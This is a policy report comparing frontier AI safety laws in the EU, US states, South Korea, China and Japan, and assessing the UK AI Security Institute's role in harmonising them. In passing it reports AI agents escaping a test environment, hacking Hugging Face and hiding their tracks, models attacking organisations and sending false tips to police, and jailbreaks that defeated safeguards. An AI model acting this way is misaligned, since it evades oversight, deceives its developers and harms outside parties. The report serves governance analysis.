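# Harmonising frontier AI safety rules across countries, and what the UK AI Security Institute can contribute

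## Frontier AI rules, national institutes and the meaning of harmonisation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them and sell the same models almost everywhere. Governments have begun to write safety rules for these models, mostly separately, and they disagree on which models the rules should cover. Some laws define coverage by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), others by the developer's size or by what the model can do.

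Harmonisation means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same, or close enough that one way of complying satisfies all of them. Britain contributes to this largely through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models and has no legal power over the companies that make them.

### Why a model built in one country concerns the others

A developer trains a model once and offers it over the internet to customers in dozens of countries. If the model can help someone plan a biological attack, it can do so in any of those countries. Most of their governments have no say in how the developer trains the model, and they first see it when the public does, unless the developer gives them earlier access.

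Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make this harder. Once the developer has released the files, it cannot recall them, and a country that bans the model can do little beyond punishing its own users. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a government persuades a company to hold back a capability, an open model with the same capability may therefore be free to download within a year.

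An AI model can cause harm across borders before it is released. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the House of Commons Library, describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment during an internal evaluation. They reached the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. Neither company is British, but the British government responded by announcing its own incident-response team for AI agents.

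The same problem also affects companies. A developer dealing with ten governments over one model may face ten tests of roughly the same danger, each with its own paperwork and its own outsiders who need access to the unreleased product. This costs money, takes weeks and increases the risk of a leak.

### Three ways for rules to converge

Suppose that three countries each require a biological-misuse test before release. Testers put dangerous laboratory questions to the model, with its safeguards switched on, and count how often it gives usable help. Country A allows release if that happens at most 10 times in 1,000 attempts. Country B allows it at most once in 1,000. Country C sets no number and wants a trial with people instead, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without. Now a developer arrives with a model that gives usable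 help 4 times in 1,000. (All the numbers are invented.)

Without coordination, the developer runs three separate exercises. Each country sets its own questions and its own definition of "usable", so nobody can compare the results.

Under **harmonisation**, the three governments agree on one test and one limit, so the model passes everywhere or fails everywhere. It goes on sale in all three countries if the limit is 5, and in none if they adopt B's limit. Each country can still enforce the rule itself. The hard part is choosing the limit, because either B has to accept more risk or A has to accept more delay, and C has to give up a kind of evidence it considers better.

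**Mutual recognition** means that each jurisdiction keeps its own rules but accepts the others' tests or approvals. The developer easily passes A's test, and B and C admit the model because of that result. This saves the developer the most work, but B has admitted a model that its own test would have stopped, and every later developer has a reason to go to A first. Countries will accept this arrangement only if they already think each other's tests are about equally strict.

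**Interoperability** requires less. The rules differ but share definitions, formats and methods, so evidence produced for one country's rules can be reused for another's. The three countries agree on the questions, what counts as usable help and how to record which version of the model the testers used. The developer makes the thousand attempts once. After looking at the same result, A approves, B refuses, and C files it and still wants its trial. This saves the developer a good part of the work, and each government still makes its own decision.

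In practice, some interoperability probably has to come first, since B can hardly judge whether to trust A's pass without knowing what A measured. A body without legal powers can also do more to bring about interoperability than the other two forms, because experts can write the methods and vocabulary it consists of, while the other two need governments to change their laws or give up part of them.

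### Regulators, standards bodies and institutes

Three kinds of public body work on these rules, and press coverage often runs them together.

A regulator can compel companies to follow rules and punish them if they don't. Outside frontier AI, for example, the British communications regulator Ofcom can make platforms check their users' ages under the Online Safety Act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as £18 million or 10% of global revenue. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. In the biological example, the regulator is the body that can tell the developer not to release the model.

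Standards bodies write technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law refers to them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, for instance, run a joint committee on AI. A standard might specify how to choose the thousand questions and how to score the answers, and leave governments to set the limit.

A safety institute tests models and advises. It would put the questions to the model and report the result of 4 in 1,000 to the developer and to ministers, who would decide what to do about it.

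Real organisations can fall into more than one of these categories. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal agency for measurement and standards. AISI is gradually moving in the same direction. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists developing technical standards among the purposes of AISI's new funding. However, a method that AISI drafts remains a suggestion until a standards body adopts it, a law cites it or companies choose to use it.

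The UK has no regulator for frontier models. As Rough recounts, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies with the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. In an April 2026 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan restated the current policy that the UK should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use and that AISI's role is to build the evidence on risks.

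### AISI's origin and remit

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023, according to OECD analysts' *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). That November, the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In the summit's declaration, 29 signatories, including China, committed to identifying shared risks and building a common scientific understanding of them. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa counts seven more institutes over the next two years, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India.

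In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Accounts conflict on what else changed. The OECD analysts say the institute's mandate broadened, adding AI-enabled cyber threats to its original work on model safety. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, calls the remit "clearer" and "more focused" in *Our 2025 year in review*. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, argues that the institute has retreated to dealing only with security risks, and points out that phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" have disappeared from its public material.

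Rachovitsa seems right to call the institute's focus "narrower", but overstates how narrow it is. The technology secretary's 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute still recognised that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI still lists alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend), control and human influence among its research areas. In 2025 it published an experiment on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, so its work is not limited to malicious hacking. It has mostly dropped work on bias, discrimination and freedom of expression. A country whose AI law centres on those issues will find less at AISI to align with than one worried about bioweapons or loss of control.

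The institute has since changed department and leadership. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, who had advised the government on technology for years and helped set up the institute, became director in August. Nate Burnikell joined the leadership as chief strategy officer at the same time. He had been head of safety in the original taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* biography.

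Ministers made all of these changes by announcement. AISI is part of a government department and no Act of Parliament sets out its purpose, so a later government could redirect it or close it in the same way. Foreign partners who build their own procedures around its methods have to take that risk into account.

### What AISI does, and what it cannot do

Most of AISI's work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. AISI tests models before and after release, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30. Beaumont describes a successful case in which AISI's staff attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from end to end and found dozens of weaknesses. These included new "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards across many different requests. According to the UK government's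 *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet, AISI passes such findings to the companies, who use them to strengthen the safeguards.

AISI also gives away its testing software and funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants. It takes part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes that it helped found.

Advice to ministers can reach MPs quickly. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November. Burnham read parts of it aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). One passage was a warning that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, though how far it will go is highly uncertain.

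All of AISI's testing depends on developers' consent. The institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model or fix a fault, and it cannot delay or prevent a release. Access to unreleased models became disputed in 2026. In a House of Lords exchange that June, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release regardless. Some of these methods, the peer said, might have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. The peer wanted Parliament to give the institute power to delay or prevent a release.

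### The claim to be first and best funded

Ministers and AISI routinely call the institute the world's first state-backed body of its kind. Rough, Rachovitsa and the OECD analysts all agree, and nothing contradicts them. But it was only narrowly first, as the United States announced its own institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. The taskforce gave Britain a head start of some months in hiring and testing, which probably mattered more than the order of the announcements.

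In its research and development plans, DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, or £240 million over those four years. DSIT warned that actual spending might differ. The planned budget falls by 9% in 2026/27 and then stays flat, so inflation will reduce its real value. Over the same four years, the plan gives more than twice as much, £558 million, to the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain the country's measurement standards.

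In October 2026 HM Treasury added £120 million to AISI's funding. If that money covers the same four years, it raises the annual budget by half, to £90 million; over a shorter period the rise would be larger. AISI also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. That figure is the value of national facilities that other researchers also use, and it should not be counted in the institute's budget.

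DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 lists just over 100 technical employees at AISI. The total is higher because AISI also employs policy, strategy and operations staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which hired its chief executive from AISI, described growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in an appointment notice, but this is not an official count.

AISI's budget can be compared only roughly with those of institutes in other countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put £120 million at $161 million in October 2026, and at that rate AISI's basic £60 million a year is about $80 million. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in its 2024 appropriations, but CAISI can also draw on the laboratories and staff of the much larger agency it sits within. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over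 five years. That is C$10 million a year, around a tenth of AISI's basic budget, and part of it goes to research grants.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of frontier models. Many are lawyers and policy officials who apply the AI Act or promote European AI, so total headcount is a poor basis for comparing the office with AISI. In Japan, Singapore and France, a separate budget figure for the institute would mean little because each relies on existing organisations. Japan placed its institute within a public agency for information technology and involved several ministries. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre, and France set up a body to coordinate existing agencies without creating a new legal entity.

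Rachovitsa calls AISI the only well-resourced institute and credits it with the largest team in the field. Among institutes that test and advise, the figures support this by a wide margin, though the American and Canadian figures date from 2024 and a large increase since then would narrow the gap. The description would be wrong if applied to all public bodies that oversee frontier AI, because the EU AI Office is roughly the same size. The Office can also fine companies that refuse to cooperate.

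## What each jurisdiction requires of frontier developers

The EU and California have the most detailed binding rules on frontier models. In the EU, a regulator can demand access to a model, order the developer to withdraw it and fine the company a share of its turnover. California requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, and can sue a developer that doesn't. South Korea and China also have binding rules, Japan has an AI law without penalties, and the UK has no law on frontier models.

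### The laws in force in December 2026

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of all general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

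The Act describes each duty in a sentence or two. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, at least until harmonised European standards exist. Companies that do not sign have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

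The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since reused most of its text, but neither state's law applies yet. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois bill, which the legislature sent to the governor in June 2026, has the same starting date. It gives developers an extra year before they must publish a safety plan and undergo audits, according to the law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

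Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The closest thing to a federal rule is a statement on 9 October 2026 in which a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its safety duties apply to systems trained with very large amounts of compute. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, directs the government to plan, investigate and give guidance, and companies are expected to cooperate. China has no single AI law. It regulates chatbots and similar products mainly through the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, alongside older laws on data and cybersecurity.

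British ministers have one relevant power. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by October. A power designed around illegal content would probably be a weak basis for requiring developers to test models for biological or cyber risks.

| | EU | California, New York and Illinois | US federal | South Korea | China | Japan and UK |
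|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | General-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500m | All AI companies | Systems of at least 10^26 operations that meet further risk conditions | Generative AI services open to the public | No frontier category |
| **Publication** | Summary of training data; summary of safety plan where needed | Safety plan (Illinois from 2028) and a report on each new model | Nothing | Notices and labels for users | Labels on AI-generated content | Nothing |
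| **Testing before release** | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Whatever the developer's own plan provides | Voluntary | Risk assessment throughout the system's life | Security assessment and filing | Voluntary |
| **Incident reports** | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others; 24 hours if life is at risk | "Immediately" | No fixed deadline in the AI law | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | No duty in AI law |
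| **Government access** | Documents and the model itself | Summaries of risk assessments | Voluntary | Documents and inspections | Explanations of data and algorithms | Voluntary |
| **Power to stop a model** | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None on safety grounds | None stated | Order to stop or correct a violation | Order to suspend the service | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation; $3m for repeats in New York and Illinois | None stated | 30m won | Depends on the law broken; up to 10m yuan for cybersecurity | None |

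### Which models the rules cover

The EU, the American states and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, but they set different thresholds. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

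California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must write a safety plan. New York and Illinois use the same two figures. South Korea's decree also uses 10^26, but adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

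Smaller frontier developers in California must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up with a huge training budget and little revenue could therefore break the reporting rule without risking a fine under SB 53.

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. That is four times the EU threshold, so the heavier European duties apply. It is only 40% of the Californian threshold, so the company does not have to report on the model in California, and the same is true in New York, Illinois and South Korea. This can change after the first training run, because California's SB 53 also counts operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If the company uses another 7 × 10^25 operations on those, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated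 model is a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois.

Many leading models may be in this position. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

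If Kaplan counts compute the way SB 53 does, most of those models are outside California's definition of a frontier model, and a law meant for the most capable models would miss some of them. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but the duties to publish a report at launch and to report incidents apply model by model. For smaller models, SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents.

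The definition in SB 53 is likely to become outdated, so the law requires California's Department of Technology to review it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider thresholds in international standards, and follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make. The EU's lower threshold is less likely to become outdated, and the Commission can designate a model without new legislation.

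### Safety plans, publication and testing

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety plan must cover. They include how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company must publish the plan, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

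California does not specify any test or acceptable level of risk. It relies mainly on making it a violation for a company to depart from its published plan or make a materially false statement about it. A company must therefore carry out any demanding test it promises, but vague promises commit it to little. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends this approach as a way to gather evidence when the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own practices, and public bodies check their claims. The report also accepts that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' submissions, but SB 53 gives it no right to test a model.

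From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be given the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the findings, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving them. The audit covers whether the company did what the law and its own plan required, so an auditor could confirm that a company had run its biological tests without establishing whether the tests were any good.

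The EU goes further by requiring evaluation directly. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. Under the Code, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, with some room for delay. They also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or no qualified evaluator is available. Much of this goes only to the regulator, so a British researcher who can read the Californian documents online would not normally see the European ones.

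The EU does not set a numerical limit either. The Code leaves each developer to define the levels of risk it will accept and to justify them to the AI Office. No Western government has yet put numerical limits like those in the earlier biological example into law. This makes some convergence easier, because no government has to give up a national limit, but it also means two developers can comply with the same law while accepting different levels of risk.

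South Korea's Act requires developers of covered systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to send the results to the science ministry. In China, a public chatbot generally needs a security assessment and an official filing before launch. The technical document Chinese authorities adopted for these assessments in 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and much of the document concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech. Many Western safety advocates want a compulsory process before release, as China has, but a model could pass the Chinese assessment and still be dangerous in the ways AISI tests for.

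### Reporting a serious incident

The jurisdictions disagree on what counts as an incident, as well as on how quickly a developer must report one. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
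- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The EU defines a "serious incident" more broadly. Besides death, the definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

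The White House statement does not define a reportable incident. Its full text appears in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force issued it after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department web form. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model. Neither episode would clearly qualify as a critical safety incident under the state laws, because nobody was hurt and the deception targeted public bodies rather than the developer. The task force evidently expects reports of much smaller events than California does.

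An invented case shows how the deadlines combine. A Californian company with well over $500 million in revenue sells a model worldwide, except in China. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has signed the EU Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, its staff learn that an agent running on the model has escaped its user's control and broken into hospital networks in Chicago and Munich. A patient has died in each city because equipment failed, and the agent is still active in other hospitals. Both hospitals restore their systems the next day.

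| Deadline | Who must be told | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The federal government; the statement gives no office or number of hours | White House statement |
| Tuesday 12 January, 9 a.m. | A suitable police or public safety agency | 24-hour rule in the three state laws |
| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | The new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | New York's 72-hour rule |
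| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the state's attorney general | Illinois's 72-hour rule |
| Saturday 16 January | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Tuesday 26 January | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53's 15-day rule |

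The European deadline depends on how the developer classifies the incident. The Code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Here the hospitals recovered, so the earliest deadline is probably the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach. If the attack had permanently destroyed the Munich hospital's systems, the developer would have had until Wednesday to notify the AI Office. The Act, which is binding, requires only a report without undue delay, so a company that has not signed the Code has a less precise deadline.

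The reporting deadlines also run from slightly different moments. California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Code's runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In a confusing attack, these moments could be days apart.

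If the same thing had happened in December 2026, New York and Illinois would not yet have required reports. If the company had trained the model with 4 × 10^25 operations, no state AI law would have required a report, even though two people had died. The European duty would have been the same in either case.

If the agent had also entered a hospital's systems in Leeds, no AI-specific law would require the developer to report it to the British government. If patient data leaked, the hospital would normally have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, but it might not know which model was responsible. AISI and the government's planned incident-response team would depend on the developer, the hospital or a foreign government choosing to tell them. Japan's AI Promotion Act doesn't require developers to report incidents either. South Korea's AI law requires covered developers to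 have a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, but doesn't set a number of hours for reporting them. China has the shortest deadlines. After a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and other network operators within four, but these duties apply to whoever runs the affected network.

### Access, withdrawal and fines

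In most of these jurisdictions, a developer can lawfully refuse to give officials access to its model. The EU is the clearest exception. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the model and its source code. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

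California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A judge could penalise several failures separately, but the total would be small next to a leading developer's revenue. DWT reports that New York and Illinois cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of the three laws lets a regulator block a release because the model is too dangerous. Illinois does forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they file an ownership statement and pay a fee, but this is an administrative condition, and the fine for breaching it is $1,000 a day plus any fee owed.

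South Korea's ministry can inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Chinese officials can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend its service, which for most companies is a greater threat than a fine.

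The Commission may soon use its powers for the first time. In October 2026 it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face incident and a similar case in which an Anthropic model attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

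These would be difficult cases to begin with, because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. As Stanciuc describes it, the argument that the Act applies is that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. An agent that attacks live systems has affected the real world, but neither company meant to run a real-world test, so the exemption's wording does not settle the question. The outcome will affect how much of a developer's internal work the EU can supervise.

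SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the stronger European law. Large developers must send California, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their public plans must also cover the danger of a model getting around oversight inside the company. California still could not have forced OpenAI to change its test environment, and the Hugging Face incident might not have met the state's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt.

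### Federal measures and the dispute over state law

The White House statement marked a change of tone, as Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes his position as apparently shifting. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, said reporting was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate late notification. It also told companies to repair any damage and work with the organisations affected.

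It is unclear what happens to a company that stays silent. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cites no statute, and Curi and colleagues found no explanation of penalties or enforcement. The companies may well comply anyway, since the government can put pressure on them in other ways, such as through its contracts. But a foreign government would struggle to match its own rules to a demand with no definition of an incident, no deadline in hours and no stated legal basis. More may follow, since the task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would fall around mid-February 2027.

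Congress is considering several firmer proposals. The main bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Restrepo (2026) describes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing them. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

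The most contested question is whether a federal law should replace the states' rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the override would apply to state laws on AI development, and that in exchange OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release despite Trahan's involvement, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

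On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

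There is a good argument for a single federal law, because developers would deal with one regulator and one definition, and other governments would know which American rules to compare with their own. However, the states have passed binding frontier laws and Congress has not. If Congress suspended the state laws before a federal system was working, the United States could have less enforceable regulation for a time. Twice-yearly federal audits would be stronger than anything now in force in California, so replacing state duties with them might be worthwhile, but only if the audits started before the state duties ended.

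The states have already prepared for a federal law that does not override them. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that followed the federal rules would then count as complying with the state's. Illinois has a similar clause, headed "Interoperability", but the federal rule must also require comparable independent audits. The White House statement would be hard to designate under any of these clauses, because its demand has no definitions for the states to compare with their own detailed ones.

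These clauses do not cover foreign rules. A separate bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted a developer's safety plan if the company agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, but the act Illinois later passed recognises only federal rules.

### Differences of wording, timing and substance

Much of the variation is in wording. The EU Code and SB 53 both require a written safety plan and a report on each new model, but under different names and in different formats. SB 53 already accepts information published in a longer document, such as the "model card" that developers commonly release with a model. Common templates would let a company write most of this material once. Agreed descriptions of what counts as an incident, and of when a company becomes aware of one, would help in the same way. An institute such as AISI could draft them without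 a change in the law.

Companies can manage differences in reporting deadlines fairly easily. A company can prepare one factual report within the shortest deadline, send it to every jurisdiction, and add details as it learns them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days and says the law creates another unique state standard. DWT sees the state laws as substantially harmonised. DWT's reading is more convincing for New York, because a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline will normally meet California's as well. It is less convincing for Illinois, where the yearly audit is a new obligation rather than a shorter deadline for an existing one.

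The jurisdictions' rules differ in substance. Because compute thresholds differ, the developer of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations has a full set of duties in Europe and almost none in America. The Commission can also test a model and take it off the market, powers that no American state has matched. China's assessments are largely about what a model may say. A shared reporting form would not reduce any of these differences. California would have to lower its threshold or replace it with a test of capability, and a government that wanted the Commission's powers would need its legislature to grant them.

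## How rules spread or diverge without a treaty

California and the EU have no agreement on AI, yet both require a written safety plan and a report on each new model. Their rules are similar partly because lawmakers copy each other and partly because companies would rather run one compliance process than several. Fear of losing business to countries with lighter rules makes convergence harder, and it has already helped persuade the EU to postpone parts of its AI Act.

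### What overlap saves a developer

Suppose that complying with one regime costs a developer c, and that each further regime shares a fraction s of its demands with the first. The developer pays in full once, and after that only for the unshared part of each further regime. For n regimes the total is:

c[1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

With four regimes and an overlap of 80%, the total cost is c(1 + 3 × 0.2), or 1.6c, compared with 4c if there is no overlap. If complying with one regime costs £5 million, the overlap saves the developer £12 million. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any real law costs.

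The formula wrongly treats all requirements as equally expensive. Illinois's law shares most of its text with California's, but its yearly audit could cost a developer more than all its other requirements combined. The formula also leaves out time. If one government takes three months to review a model, similar paperwork elsewhere won't make a worldwide launch any earlier.

Still, a company that must comply with several laws has a reason to lobby for similar laws as well as for fewer of them. OpenAI's August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had already signed the Code, so under its proposal California's law would have cost it very little extra. The final law, SB 53, gives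 no such credit for foreign rules.

A shared rule saves developers the same amount whether it is strict or lax. Four identical laws that required only a web page would also let a developer pay for compliance just once. Industry support for harmonisation is therefore weak evidence that the common rule would be good.

### Why countries undercut each other

In a simple example, two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules. If only one is lax, companies move business there, and it gains b at the other's expense. Each lax country also causes harm h to both, because a dangerous model doesn't stay where its developer trained it. The table compares each outcome with the one in which both are strict.

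| Choices | Result for A and for B | With b = 3, h = 2 | With b = 3, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A lax, B strict | b − h and −b − h | 1 and −5 | −1 and −7 |
| Both lax | −2h and −2h | −4 and −4 | −8 and −8 |

When h is 2 and B is strict, A gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets −4 by being lax and −5 by being strict. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose lax rules and get −4, although both would have got 0 if both had been strict.

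When h is 4, country A does better with strict rules whatever its neighbour does. It gets 0 rather than −1 if the neighbour is strict, and −7 rather than −8 if the neighbour is lax. Both countries therefore choose strict rules out of self-interest, without a treaty.

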